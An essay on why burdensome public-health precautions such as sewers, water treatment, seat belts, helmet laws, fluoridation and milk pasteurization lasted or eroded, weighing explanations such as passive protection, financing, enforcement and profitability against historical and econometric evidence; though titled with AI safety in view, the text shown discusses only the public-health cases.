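# Why some burdensome public-health precautions became permanent while others eroded, and what this implies for AI safety measures

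## What does it mean for a precaution to last, and what might explain it?

A public-health precaution is a rule, practice or installation that imposes a burden now and makes a later harm less likely or less severe. Examples include sewers, pasteurized milk, seat belts, motorcycle helmets, handwashing in hospitals and pandemic masks. Some precautions have lasted for generations, while others disappeared within a few years because legislatures repealed them or people stopped following them. The reasons matter to anyone designing a new precaution, including the companies and governments now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence.

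In the United States, motorcycle helmet laws eroded while seat belt use grew. In 1975, 47 of the 50 states required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, and few drivers wore seat belts. By April 2026, only 17 states and the District of Columbia required helmets for all riders, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*. About nine in ten adults in front seats now wear a belt, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), the yearly roadside survey by NHTSA, the federal traffic-safety agency. This compares laws with behaviour, but the laws also diverged. IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* describes how states kept weakening their helmet laws while making their belt laws stricter.

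The burden of a precaution is the money, time, discomfort, delay or loss of freedom it imposes on the people who must carry it out. Those people are often not the ones it protects. Dairies, for example, heat milk to protect the children who drink it. A precaution persists if it stays in force, and people still follow it, after the alarm that prompted it has passed. A year-old rule has not yet persisted if the epidemic is still raging, however strictly people follow it.

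A precaution erodes when people still need it but lose it through repeal, exemptions, falling compliance or lost funding. It is retired when it ends because the danger has gone or something better has replaced it. Countries retired routine smallpox vaccination once the disease had died out. Dropping polio vaccination today would be erosion, because the virus still circulates in a few places. Telling the two apart requires judging the danger, and people who want to be rid of a burden will usually call its ending retirement. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes them revisit whether the precaution is still needed but does not help them decide.

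### Law, practice and money

A precaution exists on at least three levels: the law or standing rule, what people do from day to day, and the money and staff that support both. It can last on one level and fail on another.

Seat belts began that way, with the equipment installed before most people used it. Federal rules put belts in new cars from the late 1960s, but only 12 to 15 percent of people used them in the early 1970s, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study requested by Congress. Helmet use has partly outlasted the laws requiring it. In *Motorcycles*, Teoh reports observations from 2023 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In states without an all-rider law, 72 percent of observed motorcyclists wore a helmet, compared with 94 percent where the law covers everyone. The figures drop to 66 and 83 percent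 if one counts only helmets that appear to meet the federal standard.

Compliance, the share of occasions on which people do what a precaution requires, is harder to establish than the text of a law. To measure seat belt use, NHTSA sends observers to randomly chosen roadsides, where they watch without stopping or questioning anyone. Asking people produces higher estimates. In a telephone survey cited by the Transportation Research Board, 83 percent of drivers said they always wore their seat belts, but 8 percent of those drivers then admitted to driving without one in the past week.

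Money and staff are the easiest part of a precaution to overlook. The board credits most of the growth in American belt use to laws that police enforced amid heavy publicity, and such campaigns take officers' hours and federal support. A state could keep its belt law but stop paying for the patrols, and lose much of the benefit. Some laws have little force from the start. Teoh calls helmet laws that cover only young riders virtually impossible to enforce, presumably because an officer cannot tell a passing rider's age.

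### Active and passive protection

In the early 1960s the physician William Haddon began to sort public-health measures by how much they require of the individual. Active protection works only if the person acts each time, while passive protection works without any action by the person it protects. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) illustrates the difference with drinking water. Protection is passive if a city purifies the public supply and active if residents have to boil their own water. In a car, airbags are passive and seat belts are active.

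Haddon meant the two words as the ends of a scale. Vaccination falls between them, since it takes one or a few visits and then protects for years. Before the polio vaccine, parents and officials tried to keep children away from swimming pools, and they had to try again in every epidemic.

Haddon argued in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that passive measures work much better than active ones, so planners should prefer them wherever proven ones exist. He based this on the general experience of public-health agencies, which is weaker evidence than a count of cases, and he wrote as a partisan in a long fight with car makers over airbags. Baker and Haddon describe a trial that gives firmer evidence that one common way of promoting active protection fails. In a community with two television cables, viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally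 made messages urging them to wear seat belts, but belt use did not rise.

Passive protection moves the burden of a precaution, usually from many individuals to a few organisations that can hire lawyers. By 1980, the dispute over whether car makers must install automatic crash protection had lasted more than twelve years. According to Haddon, the companies argued that safety was the individual's responsibility.

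### The prevention paradox

A precaution that greatly helps a population may offer little to each person who takes part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this weakness in the 1980s and called it the prevention paradox. It arises because, for many hazards, a few people face a high risk and many more face a low one, and the larger group can account for most of the deaths. To prevent most of those deaths, a health authority therefore has to make small reductions in the risk of people who would probably have been fine anyway.

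*Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose that each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of catching and dying from some disease, and that a precaution halves that chance. Expected deaths fall from 60 to 30, though nobody will ever know who was saved. Each participant's risk falls by only 1 in 10 million, which is about the risk that an average American accepts on one car trip. If the precaution causes a minute's annoyance, a sensible person might well skip it, but if everyone does, expected deaths remain at 60.

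Seat belts provide far more benefit for the effort than this, but the benefit to one person in one year is still small. NHTSA estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017. In a country of some 325 million people, that is roughly one life saved per 22,000 people that year.

So the participants have little motive to cooperate. In restating Rose's argument, *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* concludes that public support may be weak for the same reason. Timing adds to the difficulty, because much of any precaution's burden falls in the present, and Dye (2021), in *The Great Health Dilemma*, describes the history of prevention as partly a contest between a valued present and a devalued future.

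Even people who understand Rose's reasoning can resent policies based on it. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes an epidemiologist who had just praised that reasoning in a talk, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving only slightly too fast and asked why the police had not gone after reckless young men instead. John sees good reasons to care both about the people in greatest danger and about total harm, and a policy cannot always serve both, so he does not put the reaction down to mere irrationality. The same conflict arises in budgets, where prevention competes with treatment for patients whose danger is visible. Kelleher argues that the tiny gain to each person is no reason for prevention to lose that competition, but this is a moral claim, and voters and treasuries may not act on it.

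During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used "prevention paradox" to mean the tendency to doubt a precaution because the disaster it averted never came, which is a different problem from Rose's.

### Candidate explanations

If each person gains so little, it is puzzling that any burdensome precaution lasts. Eight explanations are worth testing, each with its own prediction.

The obvious explanation is that people keep precautions that have been proven to work. If so, the precautions with the best evidence should last longest, and those with bad results should be repealed. But someone has to measure the results first, and Baker and Haddon complained in 1974 that safety measures were rarely evaluated adequately.

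Perhaps burden matters more than benefit, and precautions last when their burden is low or falls over time. Wearing a seat belt that is already in the car costs no money and takes only a moment's effort, though some people find it uncomfortable. If so, easy precautions should outlast burdensome ones almost regardless of merit, and a precaution that is eroding should recover when designers make it easier to follow. There may also be a threshold beyond which people stop accepting the burden. The Transportation Research Board observes that motorists tolerate a safety device up to some level of intrusion, after which they disable it, buy a different car or turn to politics.

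The passive-protection explanation extends Haddon's idea from how well a precaution works to how long it lasts. People can't forget or tire of a measure that requires no action from them. Water filtration should therefore outlast the practice of boiling water at home, and any precaution that depends on repeated action should erode once people's attention moves elsewhere.

Fixed equipment and debt may also help a precaution last. A city that has laid pipes has already spent the money, and removing them would be a further expense. If it borrowed to build them, it must repay its lenders for decades, whatever the current council thinks of the project. If this explanation is right, precautions built into pipes and machinery should outlast those that exist only as written rules, and they should be most likely to be abandoned at the start and when the equipment wears out. This explanation differs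 from passive protection because fixed equipment can still require people to act. A seat belt, for example, is built into the car but protects only those who fasten it.

People burdened by a precaution have a constant reason to drop it, so it may need an enforcer from outside the group, such as an inspector, an insurer or a higher level of government. For American helmet laws, that enforcer was the federal government. According to GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, it imposed a funding condition in 1967, under which states without a helmet law could lose federal money, and Congress removed the penalty in 1976. If precautions last because of outside enforcers, they should weaken soon after the enforcer leaves, even though the evidence of their benefit has not changed.

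A precaution needs less enforcement when the people who carry it out benefit from it. Pasteurization may be profitable for a dairy because its milk keeps longer. European crash testers give better ratings to cars with good belt reminders, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to fit them. Firms that benefit from a rule may later defend it against repeal. This would be an example of policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who affect its chances of lasting. If this explanation is right, precautions should last where they are profitable for the people who carry them out, whether or not the law requires them.

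Habit is a simpler explanation. Many people who wore seat belts only some of the time told interviewers that they would want to be wearing one in a crash but had never got used to fastening it on every trip. Once people get used to it, they may stop considering whether the small individual benefit is worth the effort. If habit sustains a precaution, its use should stay high after laws or patrols end, and should rise or fall slowly.

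The last possible explanation is that people can see the harm when a precaution lapses. Haddon remarked that most injuries appear within moments of their cause, which has always been obvious to people, whereas a disease that appears long after exposure seems to come from nowhere. If this explanation is right, precautions against quick, traceable harm will last or return soon after repeal, while those against slow, rare or scattered harm will erode with little protest.

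A single case seldom shows which of these explanations is right. Sewers are passive and fixed in the ground, cities often borrowed to build them, and public authorities run them, so their survival fits several explanations. The informative cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a proven measure that legislatures repealed or an active one that lasted.

### Survivorship

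Any collection of cases over-represents the precautions that lasted, because they are easier to find. Sewers and seat belts are still in use, while a quarantine rule or ward routine that lapsed a century ago may have left only one line in an archive. Haddon wrote that many ancient measures against injury had worked so well that people used them for millennia. He may be right, but nobody has a list of the equally good measures that ancient societies gave up. Without one, it is easy to credit the surviving measures with virtues that the lost ones also had.

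The fact that a precaution has lasted also doesn't show that it deserves to. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that sounded continuously for more than eight seconds, and the agency settled on a light and buzzer lasting four to eight. The requirement still stood thirty years later, although the Transportation Research Board found that it had not raised belt use and that the eight-second limit had no scientific basis. Most drivers fastened their belts, if at all, some time after starting the car, and many said they could not hear the chime over the radio or had forgotten it before they left the driveway. Effective precautions can also erode. Helmets cut a rider's risk of death by 37 to 42 percent in the studies that Teoh cites, yet many states repealed or weakened their helmet laws.

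## Why did sewers and clean water outlast the cholera epidemics that prompted them?

Britain built most of its urban sewers in the half-century after its first cholera epidemics and kept building them after cholera had gone. The national board that Parliament created to deal with the disease lasted only ten years.

### The emergency board

In 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report on the living conditions of the labouring poor. He blamed much of their disease on filth, which he proposed to remove with piped water and drains. Chadwick wrongly thought that bad air from rotting matter carried disease, but drains and clean water also prevent the diseases people catch by drinking water contaminated with sewage. He had a financial argument for taxpayers too. According to Fee and Brown in *The Public Health Act of 1848*, three medical inspectors had told his office in 1838 that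 prevention would eventually cost less than disease did in lost work, hospital care, burials and support for widows.

Several attempts to pass a public health law failed before cholera crossed Europe again in 1848. The disease was in Moscow by June, and Parliament passed the Public Health Act on the last day of August. The Act created a General Board of Health, with an early sunset clause that limited it to five years. The Board could set up a local board of health if a tenth of a district's taxpayers petitioned for one, and could impose one where the death rate had averaged more than 23 per 1,000 over seven years. A local board could borrow from the central government to build sewers and waterworks, and repay the loan from local taxes.

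The Board could do little elsewhere. The 1848 Act permitted most improvements without requiring them and left out London. Leeds, Manchester and Liverpool avoided the Board's interference by obtaining their own Acts of Parliament. By July 1853 only 164 places had come under the 1848 Act, according to *Public health reform 1832-1854* (2010).

The Board's five-year term ended in 1853, but cholera had returned, so Parliament extended the term by a year. By then Chadwick had made enemies of the water companies, London's parishes, much of the medical profession and *The Times*. In the summer of 1854 his opponents in Parliament defeated the government's plan to reorganise the Board, and he left office on 12 August. Less than three weeks later, cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho and killed about 600 people. Parliament got rid of Chadwick's Board during an epidemic, so the reason was not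 that people had forgotten the danger.

A weaker successor board survived on yearly renewals until 1858, when Parliament handed its functions to the Privy Council. Earlier historians blamed the Board's fall on vested interests that invoked property and freedom. Fee and Brown report a more forgiving view from the historians Christopher Hamlin and Sally Sheard, who point out that nobody yet knew how to organise sanitation. If a polluted river ran through a city, for example, it was unclear whether the city or the factory upstream should deal with it, and who should pay. This seems right to me, with the qualification that some opponents did know who would pay.

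London got its sewers in a different way. By the 1850s many households had water closets that emptied through old drains into the Thames. In the hot summer of 1858 the river smelled so foul that members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms facing it. Within weeks of this "Great Stink" they let the Metropolitan Board of Works, which served the whole capital, borrow £3 million for sewers and repay it from a special local tax over forty years. Its engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, had most of the system running by 1865. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, killed more than 5,000 people in the East End, where he had not yet finished the work.

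In 1858, Parliament abolished the emergency board and financed London's sewers. Acts of 1872 and 1875 gave towns in the rest of the country a permanent duty to provide sanitation, which no longer depended on a petition, a high death rate or an approaching epidemic. The 1875 Act also divided the country into urban and rural districts, each with a health authority and a medical officer.

### Paying for the pipes

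The legal duty alone led to few sewers. Councils had to fund them mainly from the rates, a local tax on property, and ratepayers often resisted. Central government grants were small and went to services such as policing. In 1885, ten years after the second Act, only 64 percent of towns had loans outstanding for sewers and 40 percent for water supply, according to Jonathan Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* (2022). The water figure somewhat understates supply, since private companies served some towns.

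Towns invested more between 1890 and 1903 than in the previous fifteen years. Borrowing also became cheaper, with the average interest rate that councils paid falling from 4.0 to 3.4 percent over the 1890s. To test whether lower rates caused the increase, Chapman used the yearly accounts of more than 800 town councils from 1887 to 1903. He compared each town with itself over time, allowing for changes in its population and tax base, and found that towns invested more when their interest rates were lower. Their day-to-day spending on sanitation, which they did not borrow for, showed no such pattern, so the result probably does not just reflect some towns' greater commitment to sanitation.

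Enthusiasm could still distort the comparison, so Chapman also used an instrument, a factor that should affect the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. His instrument was a town's earlier borrowing from the government's loan board. Private lenders feared that the government would claim repayment first, and the board made early repayment difficult, so towns with many government loans gained less when market rates fell. By this method, the typical fall in interest rates explains about 40 percent of the typical town's investment, but only about 13 percent of investment across all the towns together, because the largest cities had already built a great deal.

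The government could have sped this up. In the 1870s its loan board lent below the market rate and funded almost half of local boards' spending on water and sewers. The Treasury then became alarmed by local government's growing debts, raised the rate in 1879 and did not cut it substantially until 1897. Towns responded quickly to the lower rate, and the number in Chapman's sample that borrowed from the board rose from 21 in 1897 to 164 in 1899.

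How towns came to build sewers also helps to explain why they kept them. Loans ran for roughly the expected life of the works, so the debt bound later councils too. The early builders also kept adding to their systems. Liverpool and Manchester had established sewers in the 1840s and were still starting new projects in the 1890s.

### How many lives did the pipes save?

Economists are still working out the size of the benefit from sewers, which suggests that sewers did not last because people had strong, early proof that they worked. One long-standing view, associated with the physician Thomas McKeown, credits better nutrition with most of the Victorian decline in deaths.

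Chapman tested the rival view in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain’s urban mortality decline 1861-1900* (2018) by matching the debts of about 900 town authorities to death rates in the surrounding districts in each decade. Places that invested more had higher death rates, presumably because unhealthy towns had more reason to build. But when he compared each district with itself over time, investment was associated with falling mortality and explained about 30 percent of the decline between 1861 and 1900.

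The 30 percent estimate may be too low, since towns may also have built in anticipation of rising deaths. Chapman therefore used each district's investment in the previous decade as an instrument for its current investment, which raised the estimate to as much as 60 percent. He admits the instrument is doubtful, because whatever drove deaths in one decade may have persisted into the next. The 30 percent figure is safer. Investment showed no relationship with deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect, and this supports the figure. The debts include some spending on things like gasworks and trams, so they measure sanitation only roughly.

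American researchers have disagreed more sharply about water treatment. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that filtering and chlorinating water accounted for 43 percent of the fall in total mortality in 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 cities up to 1940 and found much smaller effects. Filtration was associated with an 11 to 12 percent fall in infant mortality, and they found no contribution from chlorination, sewage treatment or cleaner-milk rules. The sewage finding concerns treatment before discharge, so it does not count against sewers themselves, which every major American city had by the early 1900s.

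They also reworked the 2005 data in their 2019 draft, *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, making one change after another and recording how the estimated benefit of filtration shrank. The table gives the estimates in log points, which are close to percentages when small; a fall of 16 log points is 15 percent, and a fall of 43 is 35 percent.

| Change, each added to those above it | Fall in total mortality | Fall in infant mortality |
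|---|---|---|
| Original 2005 estimate | 16 | 43 |
| Remove false zeros for Memphis, which reported no deaths in 1916 | 13 | 37 |
| Correct 79 of 410 infant death counts | does not apply | 13 |
| Estimate city populations by one method throughout | 8 | does not apply |
| Revise the dates when treatment began | 4.3 | 3.8 |

In *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”*, Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted that they had made copying errors and that correcting them made the effect on infants much smaller. The economists Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin had earlier found an arithmetic error whose correction lowered the 43 percent to 41, and correcting the copying errors lowered it to 38. Cutler and Miller rejected their critics' other changes as matters of judgement. Philadelphia, for instance, opened filter plants one by one from 1902, but did not complete the largest,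 which supplied most of its drinking water, until 1909. The critics dated filtration there to 1906. They also counted some first years of treatment as fractions, and counting them as whole years raises the estimated fall in total mortality from 9 log points to 15.

The populations are uncertain because the census came only once a decade. Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time, while their critics drew a straight line between one census and the next. The critics seem to have the better case, since for 1910 to 1917 the bureau was projecting growth from the previous decade without a 1920 census to check it against. Cutler and Miller seem to have the better case on Philadelphia. In a rejoinder, Anderson, Charles and Rees call the estimate for total mortality "extremely fragile", which seems right given that there are only 13 cities.

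Both sides find that filtration cut typhoid deaths by more than a third, and this was the benefit city governments cared about at the time. Typhoid deaths usually fell soon after a filter plant opened, and officials could point to the decline. When deaths did not fall at once in Washington, people complained, and experts blamed infected dairy products and other sources. Cities could keep filtering without knowing what share of all deaths it prevented.

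### Fluoride, which a city can switch off

Fluoridation means adding a little fluoride to public water to prevent tooth decay. People who drink the water don't have to do anything, so fluoridation is as passive as filtration on Haddon's scale. American cities have fluoridated their water since 1945, and some are now stopping.

Utah banned water fluoridation from 7 May 2025. Local voters had previously decided whether to fluoridate. About half the state's people had been receiving fluoridated water, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation*. Florida's ban took effect on 1 July, through a farm bill that, as ADA News points out, does not contain the word "fluoride". Governor Ron DeSantis called the practice "forced medication", according to KFF Health News' *Florida Set To Ban Fluoride In Public Drinking Water*. Passive protection invites this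 complaint because people who don't want it cannot easily refuse it.

Legislators in at least 19 other states introduced bills to ban water fluoridation in 2025, according to ProPublica. Opponents of fluoridation rely heavily on a federal review that linked fluoride to lower IQ in children. The studies it reviewed were done outside the United States and involved fluoride levels more than twice the American standard for drinking water. The reviewers said they had not addressed whether the recommended dose affects children's IQ.

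The courts have not settled the matter. In 2024 a federal judge found that fluoride in drinking water at the usual 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an unreasonable risk, and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act. The Ninth Circuit (2026) threw out the order on appeal in May 2026, holding that the judge had wrongly framed the case himself instead of leaving that to the two sides, as Courthouse News reported. It did not decide whether the dose is dangerous, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*. In August the challengers asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal. The EPA has begun its own expedited review of fluoride's safety.

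Fluoridation still has effective defenders. In *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, published in December 2026 in a magazine hostile to fluoridation, Terrell (2026) complained that dental and public-health groups had weakened or killed bills to restrict it. But fluoridation can end without a ban. Davie County, North Carolina, stopped in August 2026 after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies (Blythe, 2026, *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*). County officials also argued that individuals should choose for themselves.

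The Canadian city of Calgary stopped fluoridating its water in 2011, when its equipment needed costly replacement, which is when the fixed-equipment explanation predicts trouble. Seven years later, researchers led by Lindsay McLaren found decay in the baby teeth of about 65 percent of Calgary's second-graders, compared with 55 percent in Edmonton, which had kept its fluoride. In 2021, 62 percent of voters in Calgary chose to bring fluoridation back, but the city had to install new equipment and did not restart until mid-2025.

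Whether ending fluoridation counts as erosion or retirement depends partly on how much protection it adds for people who already use fluoride toothpaste. Fluoridated water has added less since that toothpaste became common in the 1970s. The Calgary comparison suggests that it still adds some, though the two cities may differ in other ways.

### What sewers have that fluoridation lacks

Sewers have lasted partly because closing them would be very expensive and would make a city's houses unfit to live in. Fluoridation is easier to abandon, since a waterworks can stop adding fluoride in a day and save money from then on. Neither measure requires residents to do anything, so a difference in effort can't explain why sewers have been more durable.

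Sewers also carry away household waste, a service people would want even if cholera had never existed. When a sewer blocks, residents complain the same day. Fluoridation's only benefit is preventing tooth decay that would appear years later, if at all, so voters who lose it notice nothing for a long time.

Chlorine helps show which of these differences matter. Like fluoride, it is a cheap chemical that a waterworks adds to the supply and could easily leave out, and people can taste it. Anderson and colleagues report that all 25 cities they studied were chlorinating by 1928, but that the taste and smell put off many smaller places. As late as 1939, only about a third of American waterworks used it. Yet chlorination spread and has lasted far more securely than fluoridation, probably for two reasons. Untreated water can make people sick within days, and federal rules now require most systems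 that draw on rivers and lakes to disinfect their water but have never required fluoride. So a precaution that is easy to switch off can still last if stopping it causes harm quickly or a higher authority forbids stopping it.

### When the pipes remain and the protection fails

People who drink piped water don't have to do anything to keep it safe. But even this protection depends on workers at the waterworks who have to test the water and adjust its chemistry every day, and who could stop doing so.

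In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, which was short of money and under the control of a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing from the Flint River to save on its water bill. Detroit's water had contained a chemical that coats the inside of pipes and keeps lead from dissolving. Flint's plant did not add such a chemical, although federal rules called for corrosion control, and state regulators had advised the city that it could wait. The river water corroded the old pipes. The share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood rose from 2.4 to 4.9 percent, and an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the area killed at least 12 people.

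Residents complained about the colour and smell of the water within weeks. Officials told them for more than a year that it was safe, and Flint did not return to Detroit's water until October 2015. Lead has no taste or colour, so the most lasting harm was discovered only when outside researchers tested the water and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, compared children's blood tests from before and after the switch.

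## Why did pasteurization prevail over the stricter system of certified milk?

In the early twentieth century, American doctors disagreed about how to make milk safe. Some wanted clean raw milk from healthy cows on closely inspected farms, a product known as certified milk. Others wanted dairies to heat ordinary milk until the germs died, a process known as pasteurization. Certification demanded far more of a dairy, and its supporters thought it produced better milk. Yet by 1936, more than 97 percent of the milk in cities of over half a million people was pasteurized.

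### The danger in city milk

According to *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026), milk travelled without refrigeration, passed through many unwashed hands, and reached city customers two or three days after it left the cow. Shops often sold it from open vats, and customers tasted it with a finger or a shared ladle before buying. Dealers diluted it with water, which might itself carry disease, and some added chalk to whiten it again.

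Health officials had at first worried mainly about fraud. In 1858 the newspaperman Frank Leslie exposed New York distilleries that fed sickly cows the mash left over from making whisky and sold the milk as "pure country milk". They added plaster of Paris and starch to improve its appearance, as Works in Progress' *Making American milk safe* recounts. Once scientists understood germs, the problem looked harder, because white, unadulterated milk could still carry typhoid, scarlet fever, diphtheria or tuberculosis.

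A healthy herd did not guarantee safe milk. Cows could pass on tuberculosis, but typhoid usually got into milk from infected handlers, some of whom had no symptoms, or from dirty water used to rinse the cans. A 1927 federal report documented more than 600 milkborne outbreaks, about 80 percent of them typhoid.

### Certified milk

Certified milk began as a substitute for a law that doctors could not get. In 1890 New Jersey's medical society, led by the physician Henry Coit, appointed forty doctors to investigate the milk supply. They spent two years trying to have every dairy in the state put under scientific supervision but achieved little except publicity, according to *A Brief History of the Medical Milk Commission in the United States* (Rhodes, 1912). Coit then tried a private contract, and in 1893 Stephen Francisco, a dairyman in Caldwell, New Jersey, agreed to run his dairy according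 to the instructions of a commission of doctors.

Under the commission's rules, veterinarians examined the cows, doctors supervised the health of the workers, and other experts regularly tested the milk for bacteria and nutrients. Francisco sold it in quart containers marked with the date of milking and the commission's seal. The doctors on the commission were unpaid. The dairyman paid for the inspections and expected to recover the money by charging more for the milk.

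Other cities copied the arrangement, slowly at first and then quickly. By 1912 about eighty commissions existed or were being organised. Rhodes, who wanted one for Atlanta, predicted that every city of 10,000 people would soon have certified milk.

Most families could not afford certified milk. In the 1910s it cost nearly twice as much as other kinds. The gap later narrowed, but in large cities in 1936 certified raw milk still cost an average of 17.4 cents, presumably per quart, compared with 13.5 cents for high-grade raw milk and 13.3 cents for high-grade pasteurized milk.

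Certification was also hard to extend to a whole city. By one count from the 1910s, New York's milk came from about 350,000 cows on 44,000 farms in six states, some of them 400 miles away, and about 127,000 people handled it every day. Certifying all of it would have required doctors and veterinarians at every farm, year after year, and the cooperation of every farmer.

### Why dealers liked heating

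Americans first heated milk for safety at home. From the 1880s, the physician Abraham Jacobi and other reformers urged mothers to heat it for their babies. Commercial pasteurization moved this chore to a plant, which protected drinkers without requiring them to heat the milk themselves. The recommended method in 1916 was to hold the milk at 145°F (63°C) for thirty minutes and then cool it quickly.

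Pasteurization was cheap, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per gallon in 1922. It also came late in production, so it killed germs from the cow, the milker and the rinsing water. A plant could still fail by heating the milk too little or letting it get contaminated afterwards, but an inspector could check a plant's temperatures far more easily than the habits of thousands of milkers.

Dealers had their own reasons to pasteurize milk. *Raw or Pasteurized Milk* (1916), an editorial in a Buffalo medical journal, reported that milk companies were pasteurizing voluntarily because it gave them a selling point, helped milk keep longer and made large-scale handling more economical. A dealer who brought milk hundreds of miles lost money whenever it soured on the way. Pasteurization helped him sell ordinary milk to everyone, while certified milk was a premium product for a few rich customers.

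Pasteurized milk at first cost shoppers more than raw milk, and they pressed dealers for lower prices rather than better quality. The savings from pasteurization probably became decisive as plants grew. Pasteurization coverage in 1936 fits this account. It fell steadily with town size, from over 97 percent in the largest cities to 72 percent in those of 25,000 to 99,000 people and about 25 percent in places of one or two thousand. A small town supplied by a nearby farm had less spoilage to prevent and too little milk to keep a large plant busy.

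### How Chicago and New York came to require it

In 1908 Chicago passed the country's first law requiring any pasteurization, though its main purpose was to make farmers give their cows the tuberculin test, which detects tuberculosis. If a herd failed, its milk could still be sold after heating, which gave the farmer time to replace the infected animals. The ordinance did not say how hot the milk had to get or for how long.

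The testing rule alarmed farmers and the state government because enforcing it might have meant slaughtering up to a quarter of the cattle in Illinois and compensating their owners. The state therefore banned Chicago from requiring the test, which was the main provision of the city's safety law.

In 1912 Chicago tried again with a system of grades. Farmers with tested herds could sell their milk raw as "inspected", and everyone else's milk had to be pasteurized. The pasteurization rule took effect on 1 January 1914, this time with minimum temperatures and heating periods. Dealers were soon pasteurizing about 85 percent of the supply. In 1916, after outbreaks of polio and of foot-and-mouth disease in cattle, the city moved to full pasteurization, and coverage reached nearly 100 percent.

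*Pure Milk Is Better Than Purified Milk* (2016), a history of the episode, reports that pasteurization had few outspoken political supporters in Chicago during these eight years and that the decision to adopt it evolved gradually. Pasteurization began as a concession to farmers and became the policy, probably because the burden of testing fell on farmers, who stood to lose their herds and had the state's support, while the burden of heating fell on dealers, who got longer-lasting milk in return.

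New York moved faster, although its dealers pasteurized almost nothing in 1905, when the idea still struck many people as odd. In March 1907 the magazine *The Outlook* asked its readers in the city, "Should the city cook its milk?" (*Distillations*, "The Lingering Heat over Pasteurized Milk," 2009). New York passed an ordinance in 1912 and strengthened it in 1914. Dealers were pasteurizing about 60 percent of the milk by the middle of the decade and all of it by 1917.

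In other cities, most or all of the milk was pasteurized without any ordinance. Dealers were pasteurizing over 80 percent of Boston's milk by 1915, before the city required it. In a 1936 national survey, 70 of the 135 cities with fully pasteurized supplies had no ordinance requiring all milk to be pasteurized.

These figures are good evidence that a precaution lasts when it is profitable for the people who carry it out, but they don't prove that the law was unimportant. Some dealers may have started pasteurizing early because they expected a mandate, and a few states had their own rules. Ordinances also raised the pasteurized share of a city's milk by about 15 to 18 percentage points.

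### What the opponents got right

Critics of pasteurization said that heat destroyed useful enzymes, made milk harder to digest and spoiled its taste. Some blamed pasteurization for scurvy and rickets. When a doctor on Buffalo's council proposed making it compulsory, several prominent physicians opposed him at the public hearing, arguing that clean raw milk was better.

The scurvy complaint had some merit. Heating reduces the vitamin C in milk, which mattered for babies who consumed little else. Health officials recommended oranges, which allowed families who could get them to prevent scurvy while keeping pasteurization's protection against disease.

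The critics were also right to worry that pasteurization gave farmers less reason to keep their barns clean. Health officials shared this concern, and observers at the time found some evidence that farmers were becoming less careful. This was a reason to inspect farms as well as heat the milk, but it was a weak argument for raw milk, because a clean barn could not protect customers from a typhoid carrier who handled the milk after it left the farm.

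### Measuring the benefit a century later

The Buffalo editorial took no side in 1916, but called for a thorough scientific investigation before pasteurization became settled policy. Cities went ahead without waiting for one. Laboratories could show that heat killed the germs, and investigators had traced hundreds of outbreaks to raw milk, but nobody had a reliable estimate of how many lives a city would save by making pasteurization compulsory.

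Feigenbaum and colleagues have run an event study covering 1905 to 1936. An event study lines up places by the year each adopted a policy, then compares their outcomes before and after adoption with those of places that did not adopt it. If outcomes in the two groups followed similar trends beforehand and diverged afterwards, the policy is the likely cause. Most of the comparison cities had at least 50,000 people and either had no ordinance or still pasteurized no more than 80 percent of their milk around 1930.

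The main outcome, deaths from three diseases that milk can spread (typhoid, scarlet fever and tuberculosis outside the lungs), fell by about 16 percent after a city passed an ordinance. That is some 800 to 1,200 fewer deaths a year across the cities that passed one. Typhoid deaths and reported typhoid cases each fell by about a third, which is close to the effect of water filtration.

Cities were cleaning up their water in the same years, which could also explain the fall in typhoid. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore excluded cities that had begun filtering or chlorinating their water within seven years of their milk ordinance, and typhoid still fell. They also looked at scarlet fever and non-lung tuberculosis alone, since neither spreads through water, and found a drop of roughly 25 percent.

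That last figure eases the concern about water but raises doubts about precision. If typhoid deaths fell by 34 percent and deaths from the other two diseases fell by 25 percent, the total should have fallen by between 25 and 34 percent, but the estimate is 16 percent. Differences between cities in the mix of diseases could explain this. The fall in typhoid deaths is also large for ordinances that raised coverage by less than a fifth. Most of the many alternative versions of the analysis put that fall between 20 and 40 percent, so the direction of the result is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

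Pasteurization ordinances had little detectable effect on infant deaths or on deaths from all causes, even though reformers had campaigned above all to save babies. The likely reason is that many parents already boiled milk or bought it pasteurized, and charities ran depots that gave safe milk to poor mothers. Infant deaths did tend to fall as the pasteurized share of a city's milk rose, with or without an ordinance. The economists call this only suggestive, since cities where more people bought safer milk may have been improving in other ways too. Adults, who had less reason to take such care with their own milk, benefited more clearly from the mandates.

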